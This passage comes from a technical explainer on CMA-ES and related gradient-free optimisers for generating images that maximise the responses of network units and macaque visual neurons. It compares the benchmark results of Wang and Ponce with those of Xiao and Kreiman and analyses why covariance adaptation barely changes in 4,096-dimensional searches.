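The rates for $C$ are tiny because CMA-ES has to estimate $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, entries, of which about 8.4 million are independent because the matrix is symmetric. Hansen finds that estimating the shape reliably from one generation takes a $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ of about $10n$. Since $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly a quarter of the population, that generation would need more than 160,000 images. CMA-ES instead accumulates information over many generations, and $C$ barely changes in a search of 3,000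 images.

The main difficulty is computation, since the 16.8 million numbers take up only about 134 megabytes at standard precision. To draw codes from $\mathcal{N}(0, C)$, the computer needs a matrix $A$ with $AA^{\mathsf T} = C$, and to update $p_\sigma$ it needs $C^{-1/2}$. Hansen obtains both from an eigendecomposition, which finds the axes of the ellipsoid and their lengths. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) describes this as the recommended approach because it works even when some axes are far longer than others. But the number of operations grows as $n^3$. For a DeePSim code, that is about 69 billion, compared with 16.8 million for multiplying the matrix by a vector.

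The computer doesn't have to repeat the decomposition every generation. Hansen's rule for postponing it gives one decomposition every 19 generations for a population of 40, or three or four in a 75-generation search. The codes then come from a slightly outdated distribution. Suttorp and colleagues measured the resulting loss of efficiency on a standard test function with 100 and 200 dimensions. They found that waiting $n$ generations, which is much longer than 19, raised the number of evaluations by 12% to 14%.

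### The Cholesky variant and where it came from

Cholesky-CMA-ES avoids the decomposition by never calculating $C$. It stores the factor $A$ and draws each code as $z = m + \sigma A u$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The idea behind the update is that adding variance in one direction to a round cloud has the same effect as stretching the cloud in that direction. For any vector $q$ other than zero,

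$$I + qq^{\mathsf T} = (I + s\,qq^{\mathsf T})^2, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{1 + \lVert q \rVert^2} - 1}{\lVert q \rVert^2}$$

The algorithm can therefore apply the stretch to $A$ directly. With $v = A^{-1}p_c$, the rank-one update of $C$ becomes

$$A \leftarrow \sqrt{1 - c_1}\,A + \frac{\sqrt{1 - c_1}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{c_1}{1 - c_1}\lVert v \rVert^2} - 1\right) p_c v^{\mathsf T}$$

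A similar formula updates $A^{-1}$, so the computer never has to invert a matrix. Each update takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. In the two-dimensional example, with the same $c_1$ and $p_c$,

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.990 & 0.053\\ 0.053 & 0.953\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\mathsf T} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.984 & 0.103\\ 0.103 & 0.911\end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly what the rank-one update alone would have made of $C$.

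Suttorp and colleagues introduced the Cholesky algorithm under this name in 2009 and proved its update formulas, building on a 2006 result by Igel and colleagues. Wang and Ponce's 2022 benchmark instead cites Loshchilov's *LM-CMA* (2015) for this variant. But in *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization* (2014), Loshchilov prints the algorithm as the starting point for his own method and credits an earlier paper. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), which describes a software framework for comparing variants, also credits the 2009 paper, together with a later refinement.

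The citation could mislead someone trying to reproduce the experiments, because LM-CMA is a different algorithm. It reconstructs the effect of $A$ from a few dozen saved direction vectors instead of storing $A$. Wang and Ponce describe storing $A$ and its inverse, which matches the 2009 algorithm.

The Cholesky version also leaves out the rank-$\mu$ update of CMA-ES. Loshchilov warns that this may hurt on problems where that update is essential. With 4,096 entries and 3,000 images, the loss is probably negligible, because neither the rank-$\mu$ update nor the rank-one update would change the covariance matrix much.

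It also replaces $C^{-1/2}\langle y \rangle$ in the step-size path with the weighted average of the raw Gaussian vectors $u$. The two can differ by a rotation, and Hansen cautions that an ordinary Cholesky decomposition is not enough to calculate the path correctly. *CMA-ES with Optimal Covariance Update and Storage Complexity* (Krause, Rodríguez Arbonès and Igel, 2016) keeps $A$ triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal, which saves memory. In the paper's tests, the triangular factor did not change the number of evaluations CMA-ES needed, so the rotation seems to matter little in practice.

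The Cholesky version also saves little time in an experiment on a neuron. In Wang and Ponce's tests on network units, a 3,000-image search took 97 seconds with standard CMA-ES and 42 seconds with the Cholesky version, but showing 3,000 images to a monkey takes at least 12.5 minutes. The faster version is more useful for benchmarks that repeat the search thousands of times.

### Keeping only the diagonal

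Diagonal CMA-ES sets every off-diagonal entry of $C$ to zero and learns one variance for each entry of the code. This leaves 4,096 numbers to learn instead of 8.4 million, and the computation per update grows linearly with $n$. In the two-dimensional example, it would keep the variances of 0.98 and 0.90 but set the covariance of 0.11 to zero, so the ellipse could stretch along either axis but not tilt.

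Akimoto and Hansen, in *Projection-Based Restricted Covariance Matrix Adaptation for High Dimension*, give two reasons for restricting the matrix. The calculations take less time and memory, and the search needs fewer evaluations to learn the shape if the restricted matrix can still express how the variables depend on one another. With fewer numbers to estimate, the algorithm can use a higher learning rate. The second reason matters more for image search, because evaluations, not computing time, are the scarce resource.

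Diagonal CMA-ES works best when each entry of the code affects the score independently, or at least when the important directions line up with individual entries. Whether this holds depends on the unit, but the entries of a generator's code interact, so there is no strong reason to expect the important directions to line up with them. Rotating the whole space of codes together with the starting point does not affect how well full CMA-ES performs, but it can affect the diagonal version.

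### The settings for image search

Wang and Ponce ran Cholesky-CMA-ES on network units with 40 codes per generation for 75 generations, or 3,000 images. They started each search at the origin of the code space with $\sigma = 3.0$ and updated $A$ every 10 generations, having tuned both the starting $\sigma$ and the update interval.

Hansen's default population for 4,096 dimensions is $4 + \lfloor 3\ln n \rfloor = 28$, so 40 is somewhat large. He allows larger populations, which make the search more robust and better at avoiding poor local peaks but slow its convergence. With 3,000 images, a population of 28 would allow 107 generations instead of 75. Updating $A$ every 10 generations changes it only about seven times in a search and reintroduces the outdated distributions that the 2009 algorithm was meant to avoid, though this probably makes no practical difference when $C$ changes so little.

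The constants in Loshchilov's printed version of the algorithm matter more because they make $c_\sigma$ about 0.050 for these settings, compared with 0.0032 under Hansen's defaults. The step-size path then covers about 20 generations instead of about 300, so $\sigma$ can adapt within a 75-generation search. His rank weights also differ slightly and would have been 0.73 and 0.27 in the two-dimensional example.

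These constants also make the start-up effect large. If the scores were purely random and $\sigma$ started at 3.0, the path's growth from zero to its normal length would reduce $\sigma$ to about 2.30 by generation 75. Wang and Ponce measured an average of 2.31 at the end of their searches. This suggests that most of the fall in $\sigma$ comes from starting the path at zero, and very little from the unit's responses.

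### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) reach similar updates from a different starting point. They treat the search as gradient ascent on the parameters of the distribution, written together as $\theta$, with the average score of the codes as the quantity to increase. The target's own gradient is unnecessary because

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(G(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G(z))\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(z \mid \theta)\big]$$

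where $p(z \mid \theta)$ is the probability density of drawing the code $z$. The right-hand side needs only the scores and the derivative of a known Gaussian formula. The "natural" gradient then rescales the step according to how much it changes the distribution, so that the result does not depend on how someone chose to write down the parameters. For the mean, it is the average of $f(G(z))(z - m)$. Replacing the scores with rank weights turns this into the CMA-ES update of the mean, and the same argument leads to the rank-$\mu$ update of $C$. Hansen accordingly notes that CMA-ES can be derived from the natural gradient. The evolution paths are the main addition, since they use the order of past moves as well as the current batch.

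Some versions of NES correspond to the choices in CMA-ES. Loshchilov describes a rank-one version for large problems, which restricts the covariance to $\sigma^2(I + aa^{\mathsf T})$ and learns a single stretched direction $a$. It stores about as many numbers as diagonal CMA-ES, but its ellipsoid can tilt. Another version, xNES, represents the covariance matrix as a matrix exponential, which keeps every variance positive. In *A CMA-ES with Multiplicative Covariance Matrix Updates*, Krause and Glasmachers use this technique to replace the additive update of $C$ in CMA-ES with a multiplicative one.

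## Which optimiser reaches the highest activation

In 2022, Wang and Ponce compared 12 gradient-free optimisers on network units, and CMA-ES performed best. It then outperformed a genetic algorithm on both units and neurons. Two years earlier, Xiao and Kreiman had preferred a genetic algorithm, which was more robust to noisy responses than two alternatives. Neither alternative was CMA-ES, and the two studies used different settings, budgets and models of noise.

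### Twelve optimisers at their default settings

Wang and Ponce ran the 12 optimisers from Nevergrad, an open-source library, with their default settings. Each search could try 3,000 images. The targets were units in five layers of AlexNet, which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet, and in five layers of a ResNet-50. Its developers had trained the ResNet-50 on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training). Wang and Ponce chose it because its internal representations are relatively similar to the brain's, and because meaningless patterns in a generated image are less likely to raise its activations.

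Each optimiser ran 1,500 searches, some without noise and others with 20% or 50% noise. Scores are again relative to the highest activation that any optimiser reached for the same unit.

| Optimiser | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | adapts a Gaussian distribution | 0.699 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | the same, with one variance per entry | 0.677 |
| SQPCMA | combines CMA-ES with another local search | 0.352 |
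| TwoPointsDE | differential evolution with a different crossover rule | 0.340 |
| NGOpt | chooses an optimiser automatically | 0.328 |
| DE | differential evolution: adds differences between codes to other codes | 0.327 |
| ES | a basic evolution strategy | 0.289 |
| OnePlusOne | keeps one code and tests one mutation at a time | 0.181 |
| RescaledCMA | CMA-ES at a different scale | 0.159 |
| TBPSA | enlarges its population when scores are noisy | 0.139 |
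| Random search | draws independent random codes | 0.139 |
| PSO | particle swarm: codes move towards the best ones found so far | 0.133 |

CMA-ES and its diagonal version averaged nearly twice as much as any other optimiser, and their lead was larger in deep layers. Without noise, CMA-ES averaged 0.478 in the earliest ResNet layer, while the best other optimiser averaged 0.359. In the final layer of AlexNet, the corresponding scores were 0.814 and 0.334. The difference between CMA-ES and the diagonal version was small but statistically significant.

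The default settings probably explain some of the gaps. RescaledCMA is still CMA-ES but scored barely better than random search. In the example search that Wang and Ponce plot, CMA-ES and the diagonal version also went through more generations than the others, because the defaults put different numbers of images in each generation. The table is therefore a fair guide to how these optimisers perform at their default settings, but differential evolution or particle swarms might do much better after tuning. The scores also include the added noise, because Wang and Ponce could not record the clean activations through Nevergrad's interface.

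### The genetic algorithm against three versions of CMA-ES

The first 12 optimisers did not include the genetic algorithm that researchers had been using on neurons. In a second round, Wang and Ponce compared that algorithm, using the settings from the 2019 neuron experiments, with the full, Cholesky and diagonal versions of CMA-ES. They wrote the Cholesky version themselves and took the other two from pycma, a standard Python library. Each optimiser ran 1,050 searches of 3,000 images, covering 10 units in each of seven AlexNet layers at three noise levels, with five repetitions. This time, Wang and Ponce used the clean score, so lucky noise could not raise a result.

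They report that CMA-ES averaged 166.7% of the genetic algorithm's score, which they summarise as a 66% advantage. They don't say which version of CMA-ES this was, but calculating it from their layer-by-layer scores gives exactly this figure for the Cholesky version. Pooling all three versions gives 166.5%, and the three did not differ significantly overall.

The advantage depends heavily on noise. The Cholesky version scored 96% higher than the genetic algorithm without noise, 52% higher with 20% noise and 46% higher with 50%. It also varies between layers. Averaged over the three noise levels, the scores were:

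| AlexNet layer | Genetic algorithm | Cholesky | Full | Diagonal | Cholesky's lead over the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 47% |
| conv3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 63% |
| conv4 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 70% |
| conv5 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 72% |
| fc6 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 84% |
| fc7 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| fc8 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 81% |

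All three versions beat the genetic algorithm in every layer at every noise level. Their lead was smallest in conv2, where units respond to simple patterns and the genetic algorithm did better than in any other layer.

The diagonal version did better than the other two in the convolutional layers and worse in the final layer, and Wang and Ponce found that this interaction between optimiser and layer was significant. But most of its weakness in deep layers comes from the searches without noise. In fc8, it scored 18% lower than full CMA-ES when there was no noise, but only 4% lower with 20% noise and about the same with 50%. Averaged over all seven layers, it scored highest of the three at both noise levels, although its lead over the Cholesky version was only 7% with 20% noise and 2% with 50%. The depth of the unit is therefore a weak reason to avoid the diagonal version when the target is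 noisy.

A search took 6.6 seconds on average with diagonal CMA-ES, 16.6 with the genetic algorithm, 42.4 with the Cholesky version and 97.0 with full CMA-ES. These times include generating the images and running AlexNet on them. Wang and Ponce processed the images in batches of 40, which made the searches faster than in the first round, where full CMA-ES took 104.5 seconds and the diagonal version 23.0.

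### The test on neurons

Wang and Ponce chose the Cholesky version for the comparison on neurons because it was reasonably fast and scored well across layers and noise levels. They ran 14 experiments in two macaques with electrodes in V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. In each experiment, both optimisers were tested on the same neuron at the same time, with their images mixed. In two experiments, neither optimiser raised the firing rate significantly, so the analysis covers the other 12.

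Wang and Ponce divided each neuron's firing rates by the highest average rate in any generation of the Cholesky search. In the final generation, these normalised rates averaged 0.908 for the Cholesky search and 0.628 for the genetic algorithm, a difference of about 44%. This is close to the 46% they had found on network units with 50% noise. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of experiments ($p = 3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ in a paired test).

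For studying neurons, this result matters more than the simulations because it doesn't depend on AlexNet being a good model of the visual cortex or on the added noise being realistic. Still, 12 experiments in two animals are too few to show whether the advantage differs between V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. The average response to a generation also depends on how varied its images are, so it isn't quite the same as the response to the best image.

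The settings may also have favoured CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce had tuned the Cholesky version on network units, but the genetic algorithm still used its largely untuned settings from 2019.

### Xiao and Kreiman's comparison

Xiao and Kreiman compared XDream's genetic algorithm with a natural evolution strategy (NES) and a finite-difference method. They limited each search to 10,000 images, more than three times Wang and Ponce's limit. They tested the methods on units in four CaffeNet layers and in the final layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

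The two alternatives work in similar ways. As Xiao and Kreiman describe in their 2019 version, both keep a central code $c$ and test pairs of codes on opposite sides of it, $c + \delta_i$ and $c - \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is a random Gaussian vector. If the first code in a pair scores higher, the centre moves towards it, and if the second scores higher, the centre moves the other way. For NES, the update is

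$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{i,+} - s_{i,-})\,\delta_i$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $s_{i,+}$ and $s_{i,-}$ are the two scores, $\sigma$ is the spread of the codes and $\eta$ is the learning rate. NES also uses the scores to adjust $\sigma$, whereas the finite-difference method treats it as a fixed search radius.

This NES had one $\sigma$ for all 4,096 entries and no covariance matrix. Xiao and Kreiman also tried adapting a separate $\sigma$ for each entry, but the results were much worse, presumably because the scores contained too little information to estimate so many values. Diagonal CMA-ES also adapts a separate $\sigma$ for each entry and did well in Wang and Ponce's tests, so the problem was probably how this NES adapted the values, rather than having one per entry.

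Without noise, the ranking depended on layer depth. In the 2020 paper, the genetic algorithm significantly beat both alternatives in conv2 and conv4, but did significantly worse than both in fc6, fc8 and the final layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. The result for deep layers is more reliable than the one for early layers, because the genetic algorithm was also slightly worse in deep layers in the 2019 version, while all three methods performed about equally well in conv2 and conv4.

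When responses were noisy and a good image produced about 20 spikes, the genetic algorithm beat the finite-difference method in all five layers and NES in three. It performed about as well as NES in the other two, fc8 and the final layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. Noise therefore removed NES's lead in the deep layers and reversed it in fc6.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that genetic algorithms lose relatively little to noise, which resolves part of their disagreement. In Wang and Ponce's tests, 50% noise reduced the genetic algorithm's average score by 22%, from 0.370 to 0.289, and reduced the score of the Cholesky version of CMA-ES by 42%, from 0.726 to 0.424. In Xiao and Kreiman's tests, this smaller loss was enough for the genetic algorithm to match or overtake NES, but Wang and Ponce's genetic algorithm started so far behind CMA-ES that it remained well behind.

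The most obvious difference is which optimiser each study used for comparison. NES and CMA-ES are related, but Xiao and Kreiman's NES used differences between paired scores instead of ranks and had no evolution path, so a result against one may not apply to the other. In Wang and Ponce's first round, the optimiser that Nevergrad labels ES averaged only 0.289, less than half the score of CMA-ES, so results for one member of the family should not be generalised to the others.

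The studies also differed in tuning. Xiao and Kreiman tuned all three of their algorithms, separately for targets with and without noise. In the 2019 version, they changed one setting at a time and kept whatever worked best on 12 units. Their genetic algorithm had half the population and twice the mutation rate of the one Wang and Ponce used. Over 3,000 images, the smaller population would have 150 generations instead of 75.

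Tuning probably does not explain the whole gap. XDream's genetic algorithm was not very sensitive to its settings, so using the older settings should not have halved its score. Wang and Ponce report tuning only the Cholesky version of CMA-ES, but the two library versions did about as well. Neither argument is conclusive, because Xiao and Kreiman tested the range of settings with 10,000 images, and a poor setting could lower the score more in a shorter search.

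The 3,000-image budget may also have hurt the genetic algorithm. XDream's goldfish search would have been about halfway to its plateau at that point. If CMA-ES improves faster at first, its lead would be larger at 3,000 images than at 10,000. But a larger budget would not necessarily close the gap in deep layers, since Xiao and Kreiman's genetic algorithm did worse than both alternatives there even with 10,000 images.

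The last difference is in the noise. The relative size of Wang and Ponce's Gaussian noise stayed the same throughout a search, whereas Xiao and Kreiman's Poisson noise was relatively larger for weak responses:

| Expected response | Poisson noise | Wang and Ponce's lower noise level | Wang and Ponce's higher noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spikes | 71% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 spikes | 22% | 20% | 50% |
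| 50 spikes | 14% | 20% | 50% |

A search usually begins with weak responses, so Poisson noise makes the first generations especially difficult. This could particularly harm NES and the finite-difference method, which both rely on differences between pairs of scores. CMA-ES might also have performed worse at the start under Poisson noise, but Wang and Ponce did not test this on network units. Their neuron experiments provide partial evidence, because real neurons' responses also vary and CMA-ES still performed best.

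For searches of up to 3,000 images, the evidence favours CMA-ES, and the neuron experiments are the main reason to trust that evidence. It is much less clear which optimiser is better for searches of 10,000 images. Neither study compared CMA-ES with XDream's tuned genetic algorithm on the same units, with the same noise and budget. Such a comparison would settle most of the question.

### Tensor-train search on spiking networks

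Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues (2024) tested a newer method, which builds a different kind of probability distribution, on networks whose units produce spikes over time. The journal version of their paper, *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks*, appeared in *Neurocomputing* in February 2025.

Their main generator, SN-GAN, has codes of 128 numbers. They allowed each number to take only 64 values, so the search chooses from a finite grid of codes. The grid is enormous, with $64^{128}$ points, or about $10^{231}$, and no computer could store a separate probability for each one. A tensor train avoids this by calculating the probability of a code from a product of small matrices:

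$$p(i_1, i_2, \dots, i_{128}) \propto A_1[i_1]\,A_2[i_2]\cdots A_{128}[i_{128}]$$

Here $i_k$ is the value chosen for entry $k$, and $A_k[i_k]$ is the matrix stored for that choice. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. If the other matrices are five by five, storing the whole distribution takes about 200,000 numbers. The method works well only if a fairly simple pattern of dependence between the entries can describe where the good codes are. Pospelov and colleagues think this is plausible for both artificial and biological networks, because neither kind has the resources to represent an arbitrary pattern over so many combinations.

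Their optimiser, PROTES, draws a few codes from this distribution, scores their images and changes the matrices to make the best codes more likely. One version drew 25 codes at a time and used the best five for the update. Two others drew 10 and five respectively and used only the best one. PROTES is close to an evolution strategy in that it estimates the update with the same mathematical identity as natural evolution strategies, but its distribution, unlike a Gaussian, can have several peaks.

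Pospelov and colleagues trained a spiking version of ResNet-18 to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into 10 categories with 86% accuracy. They measured activation by counting each target's spikes over 50 time steps, averaging the counts over all feature channels and scaling the result to between 0 and 1. The tensor-train methods matched the best competing optimiser's activations or exceeded them by 10% to 20%. They were also three to five times faster and needed fewer images to reach a high activation.

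That competitor was Nevergrad's Portfolio, which mixes CMA-ES with differential evolution and a method that spreads its samples evenly over the space. CMA-ES probably received only part of the budget, and in Wang and Ponce's first round the combined method SQPCMA scored only half as much as CMA-ES. So beating Portfolio by 10% to 20% does not mean that PROTES would beat CMA-ES alone. Pospelov and colleagues themselves say that the apparent advantage needs closer examination.

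Their test differs from a neuron experiment in other ways. They showed the network the same unaltered image at every time step, so the responses lacked the noise that makes neurons difficult to optimise for. The codes had 128 entries instead of DeePSim's 4,096. They plot search histories for one target in the first spiking layer, and their larger analysis of 576 targets used only the tensor-train methods.

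In early layers, the choice of generator affected activation much more than the choice of optimiser. Pospelov and colleagues also tried a VQ-VAE, a generator that builds images from a fixed dictionary of 512 learned vectors. Its images produced activations about 50% lower than SN-GAN's in early layers and about 5% lower in deep ones.

### Choosing an optimiser

Cholesky-CMA-ES is the best-supported choice for a living neuron and a budget of 1,000 to 3,000 images, because it has beaten a genetic algorithm on living neurons. Diagonal CMA-ES scored slightly higher on noisy network units, but Wang and Ponce did not include it in the neuron test. Computing time should matter little, because showing the images takes far longer than running any of these optimisers.

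Computing time matters much more in a large study of network units. At the speeds Wang and Ponce measured, 1,050 searches would take about two hours with diagonal CMA-ES, 12 with the Cholesky version and 28 with the full version. The diagonal version is a sensible default for early and intermediate layers because it is the fastest of the three and scores at least as well as the others there. For deep units without noise, the Cholesky version is worth the extra time. Full CMA-ES scored a little higher in fc7 and fc8, but it takes more than twice as long as the Cholesky version. Wang and Ponce's modification, SphereCMA, scored higher still on units without noise.

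XDream's genetic algorithm is still a reasonable candidate when an experiment can show 10,000 images and the responses are very noisy. An experimenter with that much recording time could run it alongside CMA-ES for the first few hundred images, mixing the two sets as Wang and Ponce did, and continue with whichever has reached the higher activation. An early lead is only a rough guide, because an optimiser that starts slowly may still finish with the better image. PROTES may be worth trying on a generator with short codes, but only after a direct comparison with CMA-ES on the same units.

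## Why CMA-ES works in thousands of dimensions

Wang and Ponce attribute CMA-ES's advantage over other optimisers on DeePSim codes mostly to the geometry of those codes, rather than to the covariance matrix adaptation that gives the algorithm its name. Adapting the covariance matrix $C$ can let CMA-ES learn which directions in code space matter, but when they analysed their 2022 searches, they found that $C$ had hardly changed by the end.

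### The covariance matrix stays almost round

Write $d$ for the number of entries in a latent code, which is 4,096 for DeePSim. Hansen's two default learning rates for $C$ shrink roughly as $1/d^2$, and with 40 codes per generation they add up to only about 0.0000012. If the rates were much higher, chance differences between codes would distort the matrix, and the search could collapse. In the form of CMA-ES that uses only positive weights, the share of the starting matrix that survives 75 generations is

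$$(1 - 0.0000012)^{75} \approx 0.9999$$

The starting matrix would take about 800,000 generations to fade to 37% of its original weight. This would require 32 million images, or three months of uninterrupted recording at four images per second. Shorter codes speed this up, but not enough. With BigGAN's 256-entry codes and the same population size, CMA-ES would replace only about 2% of the matrix in 75 generations.

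A small change to $C$ could still matter if it were all in one direction, because each step $y$ has a squared length of about 4,096. The best code in a generation gets about 17% of the weight, so it adds roughly $0.0000011 \times 0.17 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.0008$ to the variance along its own direction. But the next generation's best code lies in an almost perpendicular direction, so these additions do not build up. The evolution path $p_c$ changes direction more slowly, but with random scores it would add only about 0.002 over the whole search.

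Wang and Ponce's measurements are close to these estimates. They calculated the condition number of the final matrix, which is its largest variance divided by its smallest and equals 1 for a perfectly round distribution:

| Version of CMA-ES | Final condition number | Longest axis compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesky | 1.0002 | 0.01% longer |
| Full | 1.003 | 0.14% longer |
| Diagonal | 1.12 | 6% longer |

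The Cholesky version changed least, probably because it updates infrequently and lacks the rank-$\mu$ term. Even the diagonal version, which learns faster, kept a nearly round distribution.

For AlexNet units, a fully adapted covariance matrix would have a condition number between ten thousand and a billion, if a quadratic function is a fair approximation near the peak. On a quadratic function, the best covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the function's curvature matrix, so the search takes long steps in flat directions and short steps in steep ones. Wang and Ponce found that the curvatures of AlexNet units span four to nine orders of magnitude.

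In this setting, the Cholesky and full versions are thus almost the same algorithm, one that samples equally in all directions around a moving mean. Wang and Ponce suggest that CMA-ES would work with a fixed covariance matrix. The arithmetic strongly supports this, as does the performance of SphereCMA, which has no covariance matrix.

### The search path looks like a random walk

Wang and Ponce next looked at the path of the mean code. They applied principal component analysis to the 75 mean codes from each search. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The mean's position along each component, plotted against time, looked like a cosine wave. It completed half a cycle on the first component, a full cycle on the second and one and a half on the third. Cosines with fitted frequency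 and phase explained more than 80% of the variation on each of the first 16 components in 95% of searches. The paths from 264 searches on neurons had the same form.

These waves might look like the result of an orderly search, but a random walk produces them too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out why. Consider a walk that adds an independent random step $\xi_t$ at each time $t$:

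$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two random steps are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about a degree of 90. If each step has length 1, the positions at times $s$ and $t$ share only the steps up to the earlier of the two, so

$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s, t)$$

The right-hand side contains only the times, and nothing about the directions in which the steps happened to go. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, apart from a rotation. For a walk of $T$ steps, its principal components are cosines, and the variance along component $k$ is proportional to

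$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1 - \cos(\pi k/T)\right]} \approx \frac{T^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Since $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of the variance on component $k$ approaches

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

in a long walk. This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 89% for the first five together. Wang and Ponce measured more than 60% for the first component and close to 90% for the first five. (Anyone checking the derivation should know that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's intermediate formula divides by a total that is three times too large. Wang and Ponce corrected it, and the limit above is unaffected.)

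Wang and Ponce also ran control searches in which the scores were pure noise. The paths of these searches had the same cosine waves, and their variance was divided among the components in almost the same way. So neither a smooth curve in a plot of the first two components nor a large share of variance on the first component is evidence that a search has found anything. To find out whether it has, an experimenter needs to look at the responses.

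CMA-ES can raise a unit's activation while following a path close to a random walk because most directions in code space have little effect on the unit. Each code has 4,096 entries, and CMA-ES does not isolate the ones that made a code score well, so it moves the mean towards the whole code. The mean then drifts at random in the many directions that barely affect the unit, while making progress in the few that matter.

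Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's analysis of a walk with a restoring force supports this account. Suppose that each step first removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the walk's distance from a central point:

$$x_t = (1 - \alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Along directions with a strong pull, the walk soon stops spreading. Along directions with a weak pull, it behaves like an ordinary random walk for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.007, the walk along that direction would look like an ordinary random walk for all 75 generations of a search. These directions come to dominate the principal components, even if they are relatively few. The analysis assumes a quadratic function, which a unit's response is not, but the cosine waves probably reflect mostly the directions that have little effect on that response.

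### Searches travel further in directions that change the image

To find the part of the path that depends on the responses, Wang and Ponce compared how far the searches moved in different directions. They used the metric tensor $H$, a matrix that describes how much the generated image changes when the code moves slightly in each direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in code space, and a larger eigenvalue means that moving in that direction changes the image more. Wang and Ponce (2021) had shown in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications* that a small fraction of the directions accounts for most of the change in the image, and that these directions are similar throughout the code space. One averaged matrix can therefore be used for all the searches.

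In their 2022 study, Wang and Ponce measured how far the final mean code from each of 1,050 searches on network units had moved along each eigenvector. Among the 800 directions with the largest eigenvalues, the average distance correlated with the logarithm of the eigenvalue at 0.74, meaning that the searches tended to move further in directions that changed the image more.

This is to be expected if the rankings guide the search. A direction that barely alters the image cannot alter the response much, so the ranking contains almost no information about it. If a direction changes the image visibly, a code's position along it affects its score, and the mean shifts toward the codes that score higher. CMA-ES therefore makes most of its progress in the useful directions without identifying them.

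The evidence from neurons is weaker. In 264 searches on two monkeys, the correlation was 0.32. Noise controls that began from the same starting codes had correlations of 0.20 when Wang and Ponce matched the number of generations and 0.22 when they matched the length of the final code. The control correlations are probably above zero because these searches started from textures rather than the origin, and the codes for those textures already extended further in the directions that change the image. Only the difference of about 0.1 is evidence that the neurons guided the search. If the 800 directions counted as independent observations, the gap between 0.32 and 0.22 would be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Wang and Ponce report the same pattern with the top 600 or 1,000 directions.

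The final mean code had an average length of 394.8 in searches on units and 391.0 in noise controls. This difference is statistically significant but only about 1%, so most of the movement was random even in successful searches.

Searches on different units also did not all move into the same small region. Wang and Ponce collected one direction from each search and found that the first 100 principal components explained only 18.9% of the variation among them. The first seven components explained more than they did after the entries of each vector were shuffled, so the searches had a little in common.

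### A constant step covers a smaller and smaller angle

A search should also move from trying very different images to trying small variations on the best ones. In most applications of CMA-ES, a falling step size $\sigma$ produces this change, but here $\sigma$ fell only from 3.0 to 2.31, reaching that level by about generation 25. The images within each generation still kept becoming more alike until the end. Wang and Ponce measured this with LPIPS, which uses features from a trained network to estimate how different two images look.

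Even an ideal step-size rule would have changed $\sigma$ very little over 3,000 images. Hansen calculates that, on a simple quadratic bowl, an evolution strategy performs best if it reduces its step length by a factor of about 1.28 every $d$ evaluations, which comes to a factor of 1.20 over the whole run.

A DeePSim image depends more on the direction of the code than on its length. Doubling every entry mostly increases the image's contrast and changes the pattern little. Wang and Ponce illustrated this by multiplying a code by three and by five. Adding the same vector changed the image less when the code was longer, but rotating the code through the same angle changed the pattern by a similar amount at every length. The angle between two codes is therefore a better guide to how different their images will look than the distance between them is.

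The angle shrinks because the mean code keeps getting longer. Take two codes from the same generation, $z_1 = m + \sigma u_1$ and $z_2 = m + \sigma u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are random vectors with $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries. In a high-dimensional space, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $m$, and each has a squared length of about $d$. The dot product of the two codes is then about $\lVert m \rVert^2$, and the squared length of each is about $\lVert m \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

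$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2}$$

At the start, $m$ is at the origin, so $\cos\theta = 0$ and the angle is 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees. At the end, $\lVert m \rVert$ is about 395 and $\sigma$ is 2.31, which gives

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{395^2}{395^2 + 4{,}096 \times 2.31^2} = \frac{156{,}025}{156{,}025 + 21{,}857} \approx 0.877$$

and an angle of 0.50 radians, or about 29 degrees. Wang and Ponce measured 1.57 radians in the first generation and 0.50 in the last. (The angular step, which is the angle between a new code and the mean, is smaller. It ends at about 0.36 radians, or 21 degrees.)

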